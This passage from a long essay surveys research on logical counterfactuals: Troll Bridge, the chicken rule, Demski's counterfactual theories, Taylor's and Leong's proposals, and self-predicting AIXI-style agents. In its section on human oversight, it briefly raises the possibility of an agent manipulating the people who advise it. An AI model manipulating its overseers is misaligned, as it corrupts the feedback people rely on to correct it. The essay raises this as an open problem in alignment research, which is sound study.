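3. Given its code, it crosses only if it has proved a payoff for crossing that is no worse than the 0 for staying. So it has proved that crossing yields +10, or that it yields 0.
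4. Together with C, this proves that the agent does not cross, since the payoff cannot be two different numbers. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove that too by following the agent's program. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if C is provable, then crossing yields −10, which is C itself. PA can carry out this reasoning.
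7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
8. The agent finds the proof. Unless PA really is inconsistent, it finds no better payoff for crossing, so it stays where it is.

Staying is defensible for this agent, because it acts only on what it can prove, and Gödel's theorem rules out a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. One would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain of disaster, and it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat had traced the fault to an inference that runs "causally backwards", from the action to the proof search that produced it. Intervening on a causal graph cuts that link, but he thought logic had no good equivalent yet.

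An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. Suppose its probabilities "respect logic", meaning it assigns probability 1 to what it can prove and 0 to what it can refute. (These requirements are equivalent if the logic is consistent.) If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, as the chicken rule requires, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

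Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. Since its probabilities respect logic, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it cannot have crossed for the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. So if C is provable, C is true, and by Löb's theorem C is provable. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays.

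This argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross as soon as it saw more than about a one in ten million chance of getting the +10. This agent still refuses, because it assigns probability 1 to an explosion if it crosses. Demski considers that a plain mistake, and it is harder to excuse than the caution of an agent that acts only on proofs.

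Letting the agent try the bridge at random doesn't help either, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, and the proof works again if the troll punishes it. Logical induction, a method from 2016, assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time, using a model of traders betting in a market. Demski reports that an agent based on this method may cross safely for many rounds, collecting +10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

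An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing about itself, may never learn to cross if a troll punishes its random crossings. But if it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses and keeps crossing. The agent in Troll Bridge, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. It might cross if its probabilities followed logic more loosely, but Demski finds that unsatisfying, because making the agent's beliefs more accurate would then make its decisions worse.

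The chicken rule gives agents a way to cross for a bad reason, and the Löbian proof about the bridge depends on that. But without the rule, agents are open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski thinks are much more common. He therefore thinks researchers cannot simply drop the rule. They would have to either find another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps through a full theory of logical counterfactuals, or accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

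### Is it sane to refuse?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded perfectly sensible in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and I had better not cross.

Demski accepted the paraphrase but disagreed with the verdict. He compared the reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she concludes that she should leave the queen alone. She has used the move as evidence about herself before working out whether it is good. The commenter replied that such evidence can be worth heeding, since a player whose skill varies from day to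 day should be wary of ambitious plans after making several foolish moves.

Demski conceded this and narrowed his objection to circular cases, in which a move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after making it. He also allowed that the proof-based agent's refusal to cross the bridge might be sane, since it has an independent reason to refuse, which is that it never takes risks it cannot rule out. The probabilistic agent has no such independent reason, and he said its reasoning "seems completely wrong". I think this distinction is right, because the probabilistic agent's certainty comes only from the proof that it would act on.

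Another commenter suggested that the agent's beliefs are right for a spectator, because anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so in the commenter's view it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed that this was the problem he was describing.

### Agreeing in reality, differing in a hypothetical

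The two arguments conflict, because an agent loses to the Dutch book if its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, but does badly on Troll Bridge if it simply uses the conditional ones. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski described two theories, each satisfying one of the arguments, and proposed a compromise.

According to the inferential theory, we should work out the consequences of an action exactly as we would those of new information. A Bayesian agent conditions on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom, which is why Demski regards proof-based decision theory as a form of evidential decision theory. The inferential theory automatically passes the Dutch book test. But an agent that has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up" and then adds "I cross" has to conclude that the bridge blows up, so it fails at Troll Bridge.

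Eisenstat had favoured a permissive theory, modelled on probability. The axioms of probability only exclude incoherent combinations of beliefs, and perhaps a theory of counterfactuals should do no more. Demski writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be", and the main axiom is that C(A|B) and B together imply A. If you believe that crossing would earn you 10, and you cross, you must get 10 or give up the belief. Beliefs about actions you don't take are nearly unrestricted, so taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is allowed. The agent needs no chicken rule and no forced exploration, though it may try an action to gain useful information. It can cross the bridge, since a proof that crossing leads to −10 doesn't oblige it to lower its counterfactual expectation. But the agent is vulnerable to the Dutch book, and that argument eventually persuaded Eisenstat as well.

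Demski's compromise keeps counterfactuals separate from conditional probabilities but adds constraints that make the two agree in real situations. They may still differ inside a hypothetical. This blocks the earlier proof for an agent that counterfactually expects +10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Suppose C is provable and the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation for crossing is now −10, but it chooses by its counterfactual expectation, which is still +10. So within the hypothetical it crosses because crossing looks good, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the payoff is +10. The step from "C is provable" to "C is true" fails, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Since this argument no longer proves C, the conditional expectation can stay at +10 too. The two expectations never differ in reality, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

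A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in the hypothetical. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting, because the troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason evidentially, and evidential reasoners don't cross anyway. No agent could then get the +10 or be blamed for missing it.

A commenter questioned where the +10 comes from. Suppose the agent derives its counterfactuals from a system of reasoning X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X resembles ordinary logic, the original proof works inside X. Demski replied that his counterfactuals could obey much weaker rules than logic, but he called the worry serious because a system with weak rules might still learn to reason like PA and become vulnerable again. He said he had only made crossing permissible for a rational agent and could not show that refusing is irrational.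 The commenter also pointed out that an agent born believing that crossing yields −10 would never test this belief and would still be right, because the bridge would blow up if that agent crossed. The compromise shows that the two demands are compatible, but its example depends on someone having put the +10 into the agent's beliefs.

### The prediction that nobody tests

Demski hoped that agents would learn good counterfactuals from experience instead. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action differ, it has a reason to try the action, as long as it cares enough about the future and doesn't fear an irreversible mistake. He used the same $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem, repeated many times with an agent that learns by logical induction, to show why the permissive theory cannot rely on such learning.

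Some traders in the agent's internal market bet on a causal hypothesis, under which the contents of the big box don't depend on the agent's choice. If the agent takes one box with probability p, this hypothesis values taking one box at 10p and taking both at 1 + 10p. Other traders bet on a logical hypothesis, under which taking one box is always worth 10 and taking both is always worth 1.

| p | Causal: one box | Causal: both boxes | Logical: one box | Logical: both boxes |
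|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses disagree only about the action it doesn't take, so it learns nothing from the round. In the middle row they also disagree about the action it takes, but a logical trader can still fail to profit from being right. Suppose the causal traders dominate the market and the agent takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. The causal estimate was 5. The causal traders now conclude that the big box was full all along and that taking both boxes would have paid 11, so the market price of the two-box claim rises from 6 to 11. A logical trader who bought the one-box claim at 5 and sold the two-box claim at 6 has gained 5 on the first and lost 5 on the second.

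No later round settles the claim about both boxes, because the agent didn't make that choice. So the agent may go on believing that it would have earned 11 by taking both boxes, even though it has never earned more than 10. Demski wasn't certain that the causal hypothesis survives indefinitely and listed this as a question to verify. A reader argued that the price of the untested claim might instead stay where it was, and that the logical traders would then profit.

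Demski suggested using a conditional contract, which refunds the stake if the agent doesn't take the action in question. The logical trader would then keep the gain on the one-box claim and get its money back on the other. Ordinary conditional bets also give refunds, but a proof that the action leads to a given outcome affects their prices, which would bring back the Troll Bridge problem. Such proofs must not affect the new contracts' prices until the agent takes the action. That means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it is well defined, and Demski admitted in the comments that it "sounds like a huge hack".

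He had not constructed a formal theory along these lines. He called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, and listed many results that still needed proof. Readers later asked under the post whether anyone had tried and whether he still found the approach promising. He does not appear to have published the theory or a retraction since.

His later post *FixDT* explores a different idea, in which an agent considers which beliefs would make themselves true and adopts the best of them. For example, a robot's motor might run exactly when the robot is confident that it will. Demski gives reasons to doubt that an agent could learn which beliefs make themselves true, and one of these reasons closely resembles the problem with the two boxes. A trader in the agent's market can stop the agent from choosing an option by betting heavily enough that it will turn out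 badly. The trader then gets the stake back, and the prediction is never tested.

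## 2019 to 2026: are counterfactuals facts or constructions, and what follows for aligned agents?

Demski's proposals assume that an agent can sensibly ask what would follow if its program returned something it does not return. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2020 that it cannot. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, believes that it can take action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X, as it must. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, it needs a logical counterfactual in which A returns Y. Taylor doubted that anyone could ever give a good account of logical counterfactuals, since reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction. She proposed two ways to do without them.

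### No fact of the matter, or different code

Taylor's first replacement, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can still ask what follows if it takes each action. Taylor illustrated the difference between these two kinds of conditional with a standard pair of sentences from philosophy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what actually happened, and a nonrealist can accept it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and on this view nothing makes it true or false.

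The nonrealist's conditionals are only useful while the agent is uncertain about what it will do. If it works out its action before it acts, it faces the five-and-ten problem again. Taylor accepted that nonrealists probably need something like the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them. She also disliked the view's relativism. An observer with more computing power may already know what the agent will do, and so cannot use the agent's conditionals to judge whether it chose well.

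She preferred her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible series of observations, and one program cannot implement two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B instead. This involves no contradiction. It also blocks the spurious proof, which relies on "my code is A, and A outputs X", because an agent that imagines taking Y no longer assumes that its code is A.

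The drawback is that the counterfactual changes the past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expected this chain of causes to end in different initial conditions, different laws of physics or different random events. Philosophers face a version of this problem that doesn't involve source code. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes two tempting claims: that acting otherwise would have broken no law of nature, and that it would have left the universe's initial conditions unchanged. These seem incompatible if the laws are deterministic, and many philosophers think that rejecting either claim causes trouble for causal decision theory.

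Demski objected in the comments that a consistent world in which the agent acts differently may be a poor guide to what it should do. Suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and going left always pays 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such code might contain an exception: after at least N turns, go right if you have done so at most 1/N of the time. The worlds that produce programs like this may be strange, with rewards that vary widely. If a tenth of them are much better than the real world, then by about N = 10 there will probably be an "exception-self", a version of the agent with such an exception, in a very attractive world.

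Whenever the real agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, going right would make it behave exactly like the lucky, exceptional version of itself. So it goes right, and it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted he was guessing how such an agent would reason, since Taylor had not specified a decision procedure.

Taylor replied that the alternative, logical counterfactuals, is stranger. If an agent that is supposed to maximise some quantity goes right, then either going right maximises that quantity, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. Logical counterfactuals require the first, which she found the hardest to imagine. Demski thought her idea more plausible after this but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. His objection still seems to hold, because her reply is about which imagined world makes the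 most sense. The agent needs to know what going right would achieve in its actual situation, but it is learning what sort of agent goes right, like the agent that feared cosmic rays.

Another commenter proposed making the smallest possible change, by imagining code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of carrying out her proposal. It would keep the agent from considering worlds very different from the actual one, but she had already noted that adding special cases to the code is a "stupid" way to evaluate an action, and one that a troll could punish.

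### Constructed, and perhaps circular

Chris Leong, who has written about decision theory on LessWrong for several years, agrees with Taylor that logical counterfactuals are not facts we could discover. He compares them to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. Whether it is still the same ship depends on how we choose to define "the same ship". Leong argues that an agent can make only one decision given the exact state of the universe, so any alternative is our construction. He thinks we should therefore ask which constructions are useful.

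On this view, even a contradictory description can be useful. Leong imagined a list that records a mouse as alive and a cat as both alive and dead. Logic would let us prove from the contradiction that the mouse is dead. But a program that treats the list as a data structure and looks up the mouse will find only "alive". An agent could similarly score impossible options by reading the consistent parts of their descriptions. Leong conceded he could not yet say why an agent should care which of these structures scores best.

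Demski argued that even if counterfactuals are constructions, not just any will do, because counterfactuals, like probabilities, can be subjective and still have to be coherent. The permissive theory rests on the same comparison. But the most basic coherence requirements don't constrain the agent's beliefs about the $10 bill if it takes the $5.

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong looked for a firmer standard by asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as one in which the world explodes if he publishes his post. The obvious answer is that such agents would do badly, but judging this requires comparing how they do in various possible worlds, and choosing those worlds already takes a view about counterfactuals. Agents will usually conclude that the best decision-makers are those who consider the same worlds possible as they do. Leong accepted this circularity and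 thought evidence could still revise the starting point, much as relativity revised what Kant had taken to be necessary truths about space and time. He admitted that he could not see how to develop this into a concrete theory.

In January 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best post on whether counterfactuals are circular in this sense. tailcalled (2022) won with *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, arguing that causality is real even though counterfactuals are made up. Our universe looks like a process that began in an unusually ordered state and developed by fixed laws. A counterfactual is an edited copy of such a process, which we use to find out how the process works. Evolution gets similar information without counterfactuals, by producing many organisms with slightly different DNA. Those whose decisions suit the causal structure of the world leave more descendants. This would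 explain why people reason causally, and the explanation doesn't assume that they ought to.

The post also argues that if two programs behave alike except that one follows causal decision theory in more of its choices, that one should do better, because the theory picks the actions with the best expected effects. The argument assumes that a program affects the world only through its outputs, that it has unlimited computing power, and that its designer cares only about consequences. As tailcalled says, none of these assumptions is realistic. For instance, if the code is public, others can read it and predict what the program will do, as in Newcomb's problem. An embedded agent has no clean boundary with its environment, so the argument leaves out the case that makes the five-and-ten problem hard.

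In a comment on tailcalled's post, Martín Soto objected that nobody can judge whether one decision theory outperforms another without already using a decision theory. The evolutionary account avoids this objection when it only describes which organisms became common, but not when someone uses it to recommend a design, and tailcalled conceded that some of Leong's circularity may return in that case.

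### Dissolving the question

Soto has suggested elsewhere that the search for a correct theory of counterfactuals may be misguided. He compares it to asking how many grains make a heap, which has no answer because "heap" has no sharp boundary. Our sense of what would have happened may likewise be a mix of experience and instinct that follows no simple rule. If so, every precise definition would fail in some cases, and we would use whichever was convenient.

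A reply to Soto went further and claimed that only the rationalist community around LessWrong, not mainstream philosophy, sees a problem here. That is wrong about counterfactuals in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, last substantially revised in August 2025) refers to "deep unanswered questions" about them. Under tailcalled's post, a commenter named TAG made a better version of the point, arguing that the paradoxes may come from self-reference and that people blame counterfactuals because their favourite examples are about their own behaviour. This fits the Löbian proof, which needs an agent that reasons about its own code. But the difficulty remains for anyone designing such an agent, because the agent still has to compare two actions.

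Charlie Steiner, another writer on these forums, thinks that good model-building may answer the question without a special theory. A sophisticated agent can ask what happens if it takes action X, notice that its code never outputs X, and explain that it was asking about a simplified model. In that model, a single variable represents the agent taking X, its code outputting X, and perhaps even its programmers not considering X a bug. An agent that already plans with such models would handle logical counterfactuals without trying to, which is roughly what people seem to do.

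The difficulty is deciding what that variable should cover. When an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, cooperating comes out best if the model uses one variable for both outputs, and defecting comes out best if it uses separate ones. Steiner suggests that a theorem about logical counterfactuals would really be a theorem about building approximate models. If so, a theory of counterfactuals would still have to explain which simplifications lead to good decisions.

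### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent formal work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei playing his video game, it is outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. Joint AIXI conditions on its actions, so taking an action increases its confidence in the hypotheses that predicted that action.

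Wyeth and Hutter test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the agent gives to the rewards matching the actions throughout falls towards zero. No computer program could generate that sequence, and they don't know whether the agent's own choices ever would. The cause is partly technical, since the agent's probabilities can add up to less than one. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the agent learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

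Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a more general theory of agents that predict themselves. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each describing what the agent does and how the world responds. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it. If it intervened instead, as causal decision theory recommends, imagining the action would not change its beliefs about which universe it is in. Conditioning lets the agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because it expects the copy to do whatever it does.

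To avoid dividing by zero, the theory requires the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". The agent must also have a "grain of truth", meaning that its beliefs give some weight to the universe it is in, including its own behaviour. They prove that under these conditions the agent's predictions about both itself and the world converge to the truth with probability one.

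This guarantee covers only the history that actually occurs. For illustration, suppose an agent chooses between the two bills over and over, and initially considers three universes:

| Universe | Initial weight | What the agent does | What the $5 and $10 bills pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | always takes the $5 | 5 and 10 |
| Barren | 0.49 | picks at random | 5 and 0 |
| Noisy | 0.01 | picks at random | 0, 5 or 10 at random for either bill |

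If the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it can rule out the ordinary universe, where it never takes the $10. The other two universes give that choice probabilities of 0.245 and 0.005, so the expected payoff is (0.245 × 0 + 0.005 × 5) / 0.25 = 0.1. The $5 is worth 5, so the agent takes it. After many rounds it is nearly certain that it lives in the ordinary universe, which matches everything that happens, and its predictions are almost perfect, as the theorem guarantees. Yet the payoff it expects if it takes the $10 has fallen closer to zero, and it has no reason to experiment, because it would gain nothing by taking the $10 in either of the universes where it does so.

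The agent would value the $10 more sensibly if its initial beliefs also gave substantial weight to a universe in which it picks at random and the $10 pays 10. The full theory considers every computable universe and favours simple ones, so it would include such a universe. But the agent would then get the right answer from its initial beliefs, not from experience. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that judging what would happen if an agent changed its behaviour requires assumptions. The grain of uncertainty gives the agent some expectation about the $10, but that expectation can still be wrong.

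### Asking people about actions not taken

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that human oversight could provide evidence about predictions an agent never tests. A person could tell the agent when its expectations about actions it doesn't take look wrong. In the repeated Newcomb game he had studied, for example, someone could point out that taking both boxes would have paid 1, not 11. A person might also warn the agent about traps, which are mistakes it could not undo and so should not learn about by trial.

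Nobody could review every option in every decision, so Demski suggests that people concentrate on the expectations that look most mistaken. People are also poor at assigning numerical rewards and worse at estimating the total future value of a situation. They could instead set gradually tighter limits on that value, for instance by pointing out that a choice would destroy something important later. They find it easier to approve or disapprove of actions, but an agent that only follows approval makes less use of its own planning and knowledge of the world.

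Demski did not expect this to stop an agent from manipulating the people who advise it, and he mostly assumed that their feedback would be honest and uncorrupted. The proposal also relies on people having good counterfactuals. That is a safe assumption when the choice is between two banknotes, but less so when the agent's human supervisors don't understand its plan.

Designers may also need counterfactuals to limit an AI's side effects. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a machine that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. A low-impact measure should penalise the flood, because most ways of filling a cauldron don't cause one. To apply the measure, the machine has to compare what happened with what would have happened if it had filled the cauldron in other ways.

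The post argues that physics alone cannot supply the comparison, because people rarely use "if" to mean imagining one set of atoms replaced by another and running the laws of physics forward. Suppose we ask what would have happened if Mr Smith had won the last election. If we change only the vote count, officials may discover an error. If we change the ballots, voters will be surprised at how they voted, and if we change the voters' minds, we have to decide how they came to think differently. A machine would need to determine which of these we meant, so it would need to match human concepts to physical reality. This problem would remain even with a perfect method for an agent to reason about its own actions.

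### Does a learning agent need the theory?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. In a comment on Demski's 2021 post, she asked for a concrete situation in which such an agent would fail because it did not "respect logic" in his sense. Demski had none and said he was not claiming that it would fail. He thought it quite plausible that her agents and other reinforcement learners would handle problems like Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to do badly.

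Demski still wanted to know how the successful hypotheses would work. A very capable learner would presumably contain something that reasons logically, even if the learning algorithm doesn't, and one could ask how that reasoning avoids the troll's trap. He thought the answer mattered to anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning, but would not say that alignment was likely to require it. Kosoy was more sceptical of his method. She saw no reason to protect an agent's beliefs against imaginary traders if nobody could make those trades in its actual environment, and thought that standards for beliefs should come from what helps the agent achieve its goals. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but said that arguments from betting had often led to principles attractive for other reasons.

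Kosoy's approach would make the theory less urgent if it produced practical algorithms with proven limits on how badly they can do. She said in the same exchange that such algorithms existed only for very simple classes of environment, even in ordinary Bayesian learning. Such guarantees also usually assume that the environment contains no traps, and an agent facing an irreversible choice cannot rely on that assumption.

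Meulemans and colleagues argue that self-prediction matters for agents built on language models. Much as their idealised agent does, a language model learns to predict sequences that can contain both an agent's actions and the observations that follow. It estimates conditional probabilities and doesn't easily support causal interventions, which is one of their reasons for choosing conditioning. They also point out that many AI agents may run on the same underlying model, so one agent's choice can be good evidence of what the others will do.

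Their description of current training also suggests a reason for doubt. Developers typically start with the predictive model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked in the past. An agent trained this way need not choose by comparing the predicted results of its possible actions, so it may never ask the question that the five-and-ten agent gets wrong. The puzzle applies more directly if developers have agents plan using predictions of themselves and others, as Meulemans and colleagues recommend.
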